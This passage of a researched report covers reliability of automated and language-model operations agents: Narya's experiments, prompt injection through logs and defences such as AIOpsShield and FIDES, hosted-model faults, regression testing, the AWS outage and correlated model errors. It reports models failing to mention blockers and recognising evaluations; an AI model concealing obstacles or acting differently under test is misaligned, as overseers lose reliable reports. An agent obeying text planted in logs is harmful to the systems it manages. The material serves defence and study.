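The do-nothing group serves the same purpose as the server company's random sample, but server failures in the group harm customers. In April 2020, repeated failures on one such server caused 106 interruptions.

The experiments took between 12 and 140 days to produce a result, with a median of about 30, and two ended without one. Several results surprised the engineers. They expected moving virtual machines off servers that reported a certain disk controller error to be clearly better than doing nothing, since 85% of those servers failed within a week. But many servers failed before the move could succeed, and it took months to establish that moving the machines reduced interruptions from that error by about 28%.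 The engineers then tried restarting the operating system, which had worked in a few earlier tests, but all 51 attempts failed.

For another type of error, the fixed plan was too drastic. Returning servers to normal use after the waiting period, instead of sending them for repair, halved the interruptions.

Narya can also use a multi-armed bandit, a method that sends more servers to the actions that have worked best so far while still testing the others. Without a minimum level of this exploration, the bandit may abandon an action after a few unlucky results and miss any later improvement. Levy and colleagues found that reserving 10% of decisions for exploration worked best when Narya flagged fewer than 100 servers a day, and 5% when it flagged more.

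In early 2020, doing nothing seemed the best choice for servers whose disks responded too slowly. In late March, moving their virtual machines became consistently better, and Narya switched to doing that because it had kept trying both actions. The engineers never found out what caused the change.

In March 2020, Narya reduced interruptions from the hardware failures it covered by an estimated 26% compared with the old plan. Choosing the best action in every case would have reduced them by 35%. Technicians or actual failures confirmed 79% of its predictions, and it predicted 51% of failures of the types it looked for.

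In the summer of 2020, Narya's estimated benefit jumped misleadingly after a firmware update caused one of its rules to flag many healthy servers. The old plan would have disrupted customers on all of them, so Narya looked much better by comparison. Levy and colleagues corrected the figure because engineers would probably have changed the old plan too if it had still been in use. A randomized experiment shows which action works better, but the estimated total benefit also depends on how many servers the model flags, which drift can change.

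Since 2024, Azure has used a successor to Narya that combines prediction, repair and notices to customers. Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues report in *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* that the system still runs randomised tests. It also uses contextual bandits, which account for the circumstances of each case, so that experience with one kind of server can inform decisions about another. They credit the system with reducing reboots by a further 36% or more, but do not give the period or the baseline, so the figure cannot be compared directly with Narya's 26%.

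## Stale, untrusted and changing inputs to language-model agents

Azure's systems use error codes and counts to choose among a few repairs. A language-model agent works mostly from text, and it can make mistakes because a document is out of date, an outsider wrote part of a log, or the vendor has changed the underlying model.

### What an agent reads before it acts

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design of a language-model agent. The program that runs the agent keeps a list of messages, which starts with the developer's instructions and the user's task. Each time the model calls a tool, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the list. Before every step, the program joins the whole list into a single string and passes it to the model.

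Suppose the server company's agent receives an alert about rising disk errors. By the time it chooses a repair, its input may contain the alert, 200 lines of logs, a page of instructions from the company wiki, an engineer's comment on an old ticket and a note the agent saved last week. Agents often find documents by searching. The IT assistant in *Empowering AIOps* (2025), for example, searches a database of documentation and procedures for a Red Hat product and summarises what it finds. Such a search typically ranks passages by how closely they match the question, so a page from 2023 can rank above one from yesterday.

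A language model receives its input as one string, in which only more text marks where one source ends and the next begins. The model receives a page's date only if a program included it, and that date may be the wrong one. For example, wikis usually record when someone last edited a page, so correcting a spelling mistake can make old instructions look new. Authorship is also uncertain, because the words "approved by the operations team" could come from that team or from anyone else who can write in the same place.

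### An outdated wiki page at Amazon

Four serious incidents hit Amazon's retail website within one week around the start of March 2026, according to the Financial Times. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, summarises that newspaper's reporting and CNBC's. One outage lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices and account information. The Financial Times reported that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, and that someone deleted the phrase before the staff meeting about the outages. In a note quoted by CNBC, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, wrote that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established. He also announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

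Amazon disputes much of this. It says only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and in that case an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It also says none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and it denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI. It describes the cause as unrelated to AI, saying its systems allowed a user error to do more damage than it should have.

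The two accounts disagree about how many incidents AI played a part in, but they conflict less than they seem to, because "GenAI-assisted changes" could cover an engineer who asked an AI tool for advice and then made the change by hand. Amazon does not identify which incident involved the wiki, so there is no basis for blaming the old page for the six-hour outage.

Having an engineer between the AI tool and Amazon's systems did not prevent the bad advice from affecting them. Someone who opens an old wiki page may notice an obsolete server name or a colleague's warning at the bottom. A summary of the page can omit both and present the rest confidently, as if it were current.

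A program can compare the date someone last confirmed a page with the date of the last change to the equipment it describes. If the equipment changed later, the program can mark the page as unconfirmed and send it to its owner for review. This requires a link between each page and the systems it covers, much like a lineage record. Comparing dates in this way is better than deleting every page above a certain age. The server company's instructions for lifting a server out of a rack may still be right after five years, while a page about memory errors can become wrong as soon as new firmware changes how servers recover from them.

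### Text from outsiders in logs

Logs are usually newer than wiki pages, but they can contain text that outsiders wrote, because a web server records what visitors send it. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues showed in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* that outsiders can use this to mislead repair agents into damaging the systems they manage. Signatures and hashes don't prevent this, because the company's own program recorded the text accurately.

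The AIOpsShield defence cleans telemetry before the agent reads it. It relies on telemetry having a regular structure in which text from users plays only a small part.

1. Engineers mark each field of a log entry according to who determines its contents. The time, the server's name and the error code come from the company's software, while the requested web address comes from the visitor.
2. A program replaces each visitor's text with a neutral placeholder. If it always uses the same placeholder for the same text, the agent can still tell that 300 errors came from one kind of request.
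3. The agent reads the cleaned entries, and the originals stay in storage for engineers.

In experiments by Pasquini and colleagues, the defence reliably blocked the attacks without affecting the agents' normal performance. But the same team designed both the attacks and the defence, and an attacker who knew how the cleaning worked might look for a field that it wrongly treats as safe.

Removing text can also hide the cause of a fault. If a service crashes only when a request contains an unusual character, the placeholder replaces that character and an engineer has to look at the original text. Support tickets and chat messages are harder to clean because they are almost entirely free text. A visitor can still raise the error count by causing thousands of errors, because the count comes from the company's own software and passes through unchanged.

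### Changes to a hosted model

Many operators rent a language model that runs on a vendor's servers. The vendor can alter an agent's behaviour by releasing a new model or by changing the servers, a default setting or the instructions that its software adds to each prompt. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described two series of such changes.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the hardware and software that run a finished model for customers. From 5 August 2025, some requests for the model Sonnet 4, at first 0.8% of them, went to servers configured for much longer prompts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Two more faults began in late August. One occasionally gave a high probability to words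 that made no sense in context, such as Thai words in an English answer. The other sometimes dropped the most probable next word from consideration.

The second series affected the products around the model. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), three changes reduced the quality of its coding agent, Claude Code, and of a toolkit companies use to build their own agents. The first lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. The second was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug deleted it again at every later turn, leaving the agent with less and less record of why it had taken its earlier steps. An operations agent that waits over an hour to see whether a repair has worked could run into the same fault. The third change was an instruction to limit text between tool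 calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100.

| Fault | Period | What could have spared an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August to about 16 September 2025 | Using the model through Google Cloud, where the fault was very rare |
| Improbable words favoured | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Using the model through another company's cloud |
| Most probable word dropped | Late August to 12 September 2025 | Using the model through another company's cloud |
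| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Setting the amount of reasoning explicitly |
| Earlier reasoning deleted | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Calling the model directly, without Anthropic's agent software |
| Limits on length | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Calling the model directly, with the operator's own instructions |

Version pinning means requesting one exact version of a model instead of a name that always refers to the newest. It gives operators time to test a new version before switching, but it would have prevented none of these six faults, because the model itself had not changed. Operators can also pin their agent's instructions, the release of the surrounding software and every setting they would otherwise leave at the default, which would have helped with some of the 2026 changes. They still do not control the servers, and in August 2025 they had no way of knowing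 that another cloud would be safer.

Anthropic was slow to find the faults itself. *Model output quality* (2025) announced on 12 September that the company had identified the causes, more than five weeks after the first fault began. Anthropic explains that its tests were noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which hid the damage. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could examine. It promised more sensitive tests and continuous testing on the live systems. In 2026, its tests again failed at first to reproduce what users were reporting, and the deletion bug had passed human and automated code reviews. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and quoted a senior AI executive at AMD who called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Claude Code has many users who complain when it gets worse, but a company whose agent handles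 a few incidents a day has much less evidence for detecting a decline.

### Past incidents as a test

Such a company can test its agent on old incidents to check whether a change has broken something that used to work, which is called regression testing. It stores each incident's alert, logs, documents and confirmed cause. Every night and after every announced change, the agent diagnoses the stored incidents without being able to act, and a program compares its share of correct answers with earlier results. The documents have to be the versions from the day of the incident, because today's wiki may contain a report that explains what went wrong. The test would then measure how well the agent searches rather than how well it diagnoses.

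Small declines are hard to detect this way. Suppose the server company has 200 stored incidents and the agent normally diagnoses 80% correctly. The standard error of one night's result is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points. Anthropic eventually found that its limits on length had lowered the score on one test by 3%, after several weeks of narrower tests had shown no decline. For a drop of three points between two independent runs to equal two standard errors, each run would need about 1,400 incidents. Comparing the answers incident by incident takes fewer, but a company may have only a few dozen that it documented well enough.

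Faults that affect few requests are harder still to detect. If an agent makes 30 requests per incident and 0.8% of requests go to a faulty server at random, the chance that an incident is affected is 1 − 0.992³⁰, or about 21%. With Anthropic's routing, a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to return to it, so the fault hit fewer users than it would have under random routing, but hit them repeatedly. The company's nightly test could therefore have gone to a healthy server while its live agent used a faulty one.

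A stored incident also contains only the data that someone saved, and a new model may need a log that is missing. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes AIOpsLab, a test environment that avoids this problem by running small services, introducing faults into them and letting agents investigate the live telemetry. Artificial faults may be simpler than real ones, so live tests and tests on stored incidents complement each other. The paper also reports that splitting a diagnosis into four logged stages let researchers find the stage that had failed, correct it and rerun the diagnosis from there, which takes much less work than repeating a long investigation.

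Operators need an agent to report what blocked its work as well as to diagnose problems correctly. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that its new models scored about the same as their predecessor on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

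An agent's failure to mention missing data can be worse for an operations team than an obvious failure. Suppose the logs from one hall are missing and the agent reports that it found no errors. An engineer will probably conclude that none of the halls had errors, and so may the next agent if the report goes into a shared store of notes. The program that runs the agent has a record of every failed tool call, so it can attach that list to the report without relying on the model to mention it. A regression test can include incidents with a file deliberately removed and count how often the agent reports that the file is missing.

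The model may behave differently in such a test than in real work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. He expects test results to become more misleading over time. A replayed incident with last year's dates is easy to recognise as a test. Checking a sample of real reports against the tool records is therefore also worthwhile.

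### Labels for trust and age

Cleaning works best on regular logs. A more general approach, information-flow control, labels every piece of data and restricts what the agent may do after reading it. In the simplest version, described in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), each item is either trusted or untrusted, and anything the agent produces from several items is untrusted if any of them is. Before each tool call, an ordinary program checks the label and blocks consequential actions that depend on untrusted data.

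The labels are in a separate metadata field, so adding a sentence to a log that attributes it to an administrator cannot change the sentence's label. A label can also list everyone who could have written an item. If the operations team can edit one page and the network team can edit another, the label on a summary of the two pages lists both teams.

A strict version of this rule would make a repair agent almost useless. As soon as it read one log entry with a visitor's text, everything it did afterwards would count as untrusted, and it could no longer drain a server. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the main model:

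1. A tool returns a log entry. The program leaves the trusted fields visible, stores the visitor's text in a variable and gives the main model only the variable's name.
2. The main model can pass the variable to another tool, for instance to copy the text into a ticket, without reading it.
3. If the agent needs to know something about the text, a second model reads it. This model has no tools, and the program can force it to answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no.
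4. The answer remains untrusted, but its label records that it can only be yes or no. A rule may allow such a small answer to influence an action.

A malicious entry could still make the second model wrongly answer yes and cause one needless drain, but it could not make the agent delete a database, because a yes-or-no answer cannot contain that instruction.

CaMeL, an earlier system with a similar division of labour, has the main model write a program for the whole task before it reads any tool output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends this to groups of agents and tests it partly on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. Because the model has to write code for results it has not yet received, the researchers first had to document the exact format of every tool's output. They regard this as a modest, one-time job, but it may be a bigger one for an operator with hundreds of old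 monitoring tools. The documentation would also become wrong if an upstream change renamed a field. *Flowsh* (2026) applies information-flow control to a shell, the text interface through which engineers and agents run commands on a server.

FIDES tracks trust and secrecy but not age, so Amazon's wiki page would probably have counted as trusted. Its method requires only that two labels always combine into one in a consistent way, and dates do this too. The date of a conclusion can simply be the earliest date among the items behind it. The server company could then label its inputs like this:

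| Input | Who could have influenced it | Confirmed as of | What it may trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk error count from the company's program | The company | Two minutes ago | Draining the server |
| Text of a visitor's failed request | Anyone | Two minutes ago | Nothing by itself |
| Wiki page about disk errors | Operations staff | Before the last firmware update | A suggestion to an engineer |
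| The agent's note from last week | Everyone whose text went into it | The earliest date among its sources | Only what all of its sources may trigger |

The company would need different time limits for different kinds of data. A single limit of ten minutes would block any repair after the agent had read a manual, because the manual would be older than that.

### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues measured the drawbacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. It also includes 36 goals that an attacker tries to achieve by planting instructions in the data. The table compares FIDES with a basic agent, both using GPT-4o. The last column gives the average across the four groups of tasks, without attacks.

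| Agent | Label checks | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 152 | 84% |
| Basic | On | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES | Off | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 50% |

The checks stopped every attack, with or without hidden variables. Hiding the text lets the agent complete more tasks under the checks, but the completion rate with FIDES is still about 34 percentage points lower than with the unprotected agent. Part of the gap comes from the model's difficulty with variables. On the travel tasks, FIDES completed 41% with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a stronger model. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

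A better model cannot remove the rest of the loss, because the rules block some tasks on purpose. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but the agent may no longer make payments once it has read the untrusted file. Repair agents similarly follow pages of instructions, so their operators would have to decide who may edit those pages before labeling them as trusted.

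The perfect security score also depends on the researchers having labelled as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used. An operator has to guess where attacks will come from. If the operator wrongly labels a field as trusted, the checks let through whatever an attacker writes there.

Labels can lead an agent to decide on less evidence. In one task, the agent was supposed to change a password if it found a suspicious payment. The payment's description was hidden because it was untrusted, so the agent judged the payment by its size alone and changed the password. The rules allowed this because the agent had read only trusted data. A repair agent might likewise drain a server because of its error count when a hidden message would have explained the errors.

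Computing costs also rise. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), CaMeL processed 2.82 times as much input text and generated 2.73 times as much output text as an unprotected agent on the median AgentDojo task, the most of all the defences compared. A program that only cleaned tool outputs processed about half as much input text as the unprotected agent, generated 2.67 times as much output text, and gave similar or better security. During an outage, the added delay may matter more than the price. Storing the labels need not be expensive if the system records identifiers, hashes and labels with pointers to the data instead of full copies, as *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends.

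### Raghavan and Schneier on integrity in decision loops

Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier doubt that any such measures can make today's agents secure. Their essay *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025) starts from a model that US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed for fighter pilots, who repeatedly observe, orient themselves, decide and act. Pilots could mostly trust what they observed, because fooling a radar takes physical effort. An agent reads text that anyone may have written, so an attacker can supply its observations and get it to do what the attacker wants, even if it interprets every input correctly.

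They attribute the problem to the language model itself, which processes instructions and data in the same way. "No mechanism exists to mark token privileges", they write, where a token is a word or part of a word. They reject the usual remedies because attackers can imitate the markers that separate instructions from data, and adding a second model gives attackers another target. An agent's memory can also preserve an attack, since a summary of a poisoned conversation still contains the attack, and deleting the memory deletes everything useful in it. They conclude that an agent can be only two of fast, smart and secure, and argue that integrity has to be part of the architecture from the start.

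FIDES supports the last point and weakens some of the others. It keeps its labels outside the model, where no text can forge them, so it doesn't need privileged tokens. Attackers can also target its second model, but that model has no tools and can pass on little when the program restricts its answers. Memory is also less risky if each note records its sources, because engineers can then delete only the poisoned notes.

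The evidence for the three-way trade-off is stronger. FIDES gains security but cannot complete some tasks that an unprotected agent could, and CaMeL also needs nearly three times as much text. AIOpsShield seems to be an exception, since Pasquini and colleagues found no loss of performance. It can avoid the trade-off because a diagnosis rarely depends on text written by visitors, whereas an agent that has to act on emails or tickets needs the text in them.

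Engineers have made services dependable by running several copies on machines that fail. Raghavan and Schneier describe this in their essay, so their claim that reliable systems cannot stand on unreliable foundations is too strong. But copies help only if they don't all fail for the same reason, and two agents that read the same wiki page would make the same mistake.

Their most lasting objection is that integrity requires checking what data mean as well as where they came from, and none of these defences checks meaning. Under FIDES, the second model can still write a misleading summary of a malicious email, and Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make it return an empty one. The defences also rely on the main model and the tools being trustworthy, so none of their checks would have caught the faults in Anthropic's servers. They would also have missed the wrong temperatures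 in the six-day incident, which were recent and came from the company's own program.

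## How one data fault becomes a system-wide failure

The company had retrained its only model on wrong temperatures from one hall, so by the fifth day of the six-day incident those temperatures were influencing decisions in every hall. The other halls suffered little harm in that example, but a worse fault could have spread the same way.

### When a decision loop is a single point of failure

A single point of failure is a part whose failure brings down the whole system. A decision loop is one if and only if many components depend on it, its faults reach them at about the same time, and nothing independent can take over. For example, if the server company's engineers can switch to fixed temperature limits and a separate set of sensors, a fault in the model causes only minor disruption.

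Systems often become linked by sharing a data source. Suppose the draining program, the cooling system and the program that assigns new work all use the same temperature feed. If the feed is eight degrees too high, the company drains healthy servers, wastes electricity on cooling and crowds new work into other halls. Three teams may then investigate these as unrelated problems, even though each program is working as intended.

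A shared model can spread a fault even if every site has its own sensors. If the model misreads a new type of server, it misreads that server in every hall. Companies that rent the same language model face the same risk. The faults on Anthropic's servers in August 2025, for example, affected otherwise unrelated customers.

Simultaneous distribution removes the chance to learn from the first failure. Cloudflare's faulty feature file, for instance, went to its whole network within minutes. (Staged release, which a later section covers, sends a change to a small part of the system first.)

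The damage also depends on whether the system acts faster than anyone can detect a mistake. Suppose a bad file makes the model flag every server, and the program drains 100 servers a minute. The company can spare 1,500 servers, so it runs short after 15 minutes. If engineers need 20 minutes to notice the problem and stop the program, they can't prevent the shortage. At 10 servers a minute, the program would have drained only 200 in that time.

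Draining can also feed on itself. The work of a drained server moves to other servers, which then run hotter, and the model may flag some of those too. If each drain leads on average to g further drains, one wrong drain becomes

1 + g + g² + … = 1 / (1 − g)

drains in total. That is 2 drains if g is 0.5 and 10 if g is 0.9. If g reaches 1, the process continues until servers run out or someone stops it. Because g rises as spare capacity shrinks, a model that has been harmless for years can start a runaway on a busy day.

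Monitors that use the same data will not reveal the fault. A dashboard connected to the faulty temperature feed shows hot servers, which makes draining them look justified. Engineers need a measurement that does not pass through the feed, such as the number of failed customer requests.

Finally, an outage lasts longer if the repair tools depend on the failed system. If engineers log in through a service that runs on the drained servers, they have to restore that service before they can start fixing the original fault.

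### The arithmetic of shared causes

Engineers often install several detectors so that one can fail safely. Suppose a company has three, and each fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, all three fail on the same day with probability

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or once in a million days, which is about 2,700 years.

Now suppose a tenth of each detector's failures have a cause that disables all three, such as a bad data feed. This is a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate components fail for one shared reason. The shared cause occurs on 0.1 × 1% = 0.1% of days, and the detectors fail independently on the remaining 0.9%. The probability that all three fail together is now

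0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001

or once in about 1,000 days, less than three years. A shared cause behind only a tenth of the failures has made a total failure about 1,000 times more frequent.

Adding a fourth detector hardly helps, because the shared cause still makes all the detectors fail together about once in 1,000 days. If their failures were independent, all four would fail together once in 100 million days. The company would gain more by giving one detector its own data source.

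This calculation is a simple form of the beta-factor model. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, describes the model as perhaps the most common approach across industries. Beta is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause, here 10%. The model assumes that a common cause always disables every component, so it can overstate the risk from causes that affect only some of them.

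A checklist in the international safety standard IEC 61508 gives a beta of between 1% and 10% for sensors, depending on how well the designers separated them. Even at 1%, the three detectors would all fail together about once in 10,000 days, 100 times as often as independent ones. Critics say the checklist's scores seem arbitrary and that nobody has explained them. The values also come from work on physical equipment, and programs that run the same model on the same feed could have a much higher beta.

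Rausand and Lundteigen divide a shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, the property that exposes several components to that root cause. In the case of the wrong temperatures, the root cause was an error in the collecting program, and the coupling factor was that several systems relied on its readings. Components can also be coupled by sharing software, maintenance staff, procedures or a location. An operator can look for coupling factors in advance without guessing which root cause will occur.

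Common-cause failures differ from cascades, in which one failed component brings down the next. One incident can include both, as happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other companies.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 happened when ordinary automation, not AI, applied an outdated network plan. An AI system that acts on stale data could cause an outage in the same way.

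AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to the automation that manages DNS, the directory that computers use to turn a name into a network address. The affected name belonged to DynamoDB, a database service, in AWS's northern Virginia region. The failure developed as follows:

1. A program called the DNS Planner regularly produced a plan of which machines should receive DynamoDB's traffic.
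2. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, ran in separate locations and applied the plans. Before starting, each copy checked once that its plan was newer than the last one applied.
3. One Enactor became unusually slow. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
4. The slow Enactor then replaced the newer plan with its old one. Its check had been correct at the start but was now out of date.
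5. The second Enactor ran a routine clean-up that deleted very old plans, including the one now in use. This removed all of DynamoDB's addresses and left the system in a state where no Enactor could apply another plan.

The three Enactors protected AWS against the loss of one location, but they all ran the same program and got their plans from the same source. Having several Enactors also made this fault possible, since it required one to interfere with another. The freshness check had the same weakness as an agent that reads a server's state, spends ten minutes on a diagnosis and then acts without reading the state again.

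At 11:48 pm Pacific time, systems that needed a new connection to DynamoDB in the region began to fail. Engineers identified DNS as the source after 50 minutes. Some of their internal tools had also failed, and they repaired the most important ones by 1:15 am. They restored the DNS records by 2:25 am, but the wider disruption lasted almost 12 more hours.

Much of the delay came from EC2, the service that rents out servers. A management program holds a temporary lease on each physical machine, and it needs DynamoDB to renew the leases. Many leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew so many that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited incoming work and restarted some of the management machines. All the leases were back by 5:28 am.

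New servers then went into use before they had received their network settings. Automatic health checks failed on working machines, so the checking system repeatedly removed them from service and put them back. This extra work slowed the health checks, and the delays caused the automation to take whole locations out of service. At 9:36 am, engineers turned off this automatic response and returned the working machines to service.

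The customer support website failed differently. It had moved to another region as planned, and its designers had prepared for the account-data system to stop responding. Instead, that system returned invalid responses, which blocked legitimate customers. An AI system can have the same gap if its fallback starts when data stop arriving but not when the data are wrong.

The damage was limited because some parts of the system could work independently. Servers that customers had started before the outage kept running. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although updates to and from Virginia were delayed. Afterwards, AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix them.

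### Algorithmic monoculture

Separate companies can also create a shared weakness by choosing the same model. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after farms that grow one crop and can lose all of it to a single disease.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even if nothing unexpected happens. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. They choose in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. Each firm can rank applicants using its own recruiters or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

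In this example with invented numbers, only one of three applicants is suitable. The algorithm ranks that person first 62% of the time, second 19% and third 19%. Each firm's recruiters rank the person first 55% of the time, second 22.5% and third 22.5%.

| Who ranks the applicants | Chance that either firm hires the suitable person | Chance for each firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms use the algorithm | 81% | 40.5% |
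| Both firms use their own recruiters | 85% | 42.4% |

The recruiters do better together because the second firm reassesses the remaining applicants. With the algorithm, the second firm only gets the next name on a list that has already been wrong once. But each firm has a reason to use the algorithm. If one firm switches alone, its chance rises from 42.4% to about 47%, while the other firm's falls to about 40.1%. The other firm can then raise its chance to 40.5% by switching too, which leaves both worse off than if neither had switched.

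Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen under fairly general conditions on how the rankings are made, but the result doesn't mean it usually does. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss of welfare in one kind of hiring market and concluded that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk overall.

The hiring model applies only partly to operations. It resembles two agents that each investigate one of several possible causes of an outage, where a second independent opinion is valuable after the first guess fails. It does not describe two companies whose detectors miss the same attack, because neither company takes anything from the other. The risk in that case depends mainly on how often different models make the same mistake.

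### Shared mistakes among language models

Operators who use language models from different companies may still see them make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' existing answers to multiple-choice questions. In one collection of 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a second collection, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

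Models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same company or shared a basic design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. This is a problem for an operator that uses one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it marked shared mistakes as correct and gave inflated scores to models less accurate than itself.

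Later studies measured how often a whole group fails together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of statements and asked how the statements in each pair were related. Measured against the majority view of 100 people, each model was wrong about a third of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. In beta-factor terms, about 16% of an average model's errors were shared by all nine.

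Kohli also calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this gives about 2.2 votes. Adding more similar judges could not raise the number above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

Even correlations between pairs of monitors can understate the risk that all of them fail together. Suppose three monitors are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are independent. If either one or all three are wrong in every case, and the four possible combinations are equally common, all three are wrong together 25% of the time. If either none or two are wrong in every case, and those four combinations are equally common, all three are never wrong together. Comparing the monitors only in pairs would not distinguish these two situations.

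Chen (2026) found such a gap in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. All 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

Most of these results come from test questions, and some shared mistakes may be faults in the tests, since every good model appears to fail when the answer key is wrong. Forecasting is somewhat closer to operational work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that three leading models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Agents in operations may also read the same logs and wiki pages, which would add to any similarity between the models.

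### The case for central systems

Shared systems also have advantages. A company can afford better engineers and more testing for one model than for ten, and it can correct one model faster. AWS switched off its faulty automation worldwide, and Cloudflare ended the worst of its outage by replacing one file.

Whether this outweighs the risk depends on how much worse it is for many sites to fail together. Suppose ten plants have separate detectors that each fail on 1% of days. Over 1,000 days, the detectors fail 100 times in total. A well-maintained central detector that fails on 0.2% of days fails twice in that time, but each failure affects all ten plants, for 20 plant failures in total. If ten simultaneous failures do ten times as much damage as one, the central detector causes a fifth as much damage as the separate ones.

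The central detector becomes the worse choice if a simultaneous failure costs more than 50 times as much as a failure at one plant. This may be true of power plants that back each other up, but it is less likely for ten warehouses that share no customers or equipment.

Diversity also has drawbacks. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid mixing different kinds of safety equipment because it adds complexity and the risk of maintenance errors. Repairs can also go wrong when organisations have many systems to fix. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 internal staff, to patch flaws that an AI model had exposed. A spokesperson for US senator Mark Warner linked botched patches to outages at banks and at the National Security Agency.

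A different model may also be a worse one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose an operator's main model accepts 10% of false diagnoses. A checker from the same family also accepts 10%, and the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.36, so about 4.2% of false diagnoses get past both. With a checker from another family and a correlation of 0.26, that share falls to 3.3% if the checker is equally accurate, but rises to 5.1% if it accepts 20% of false diagnoses.

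Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models in pairs and estimated each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the internal activity, that rate was slightly higher for pairs from different families (8.9%) than for pairs from the same family (8.4%).

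Voting does not reliably solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but that answer was often not the one that won the vote. On Kohli's three language tasks, the best judge also matched or beat the panel.

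These results favour one good model over a committee of similar ones, but an independent check is still useful. The central detector in the example fails on 0.2% of days. Suppose each plant also has a simple alarm with its own sensor, which fails on 5% of days. If the two fail independently, a given plant loses both on 0.01% of days, or once in 10,000. The simple alarm is much less accurate than the central detector, but it helps because it fails for different reasons.

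### Evidence that drift itself has caused such a failure

There is no well-documented case of AI drift alone causing a system-wide failure. The fault at AWS was in ordinary automation. Cloudflare's outage involved a machine-learning system, but it was caused by an upstream change rather than a change in the world.

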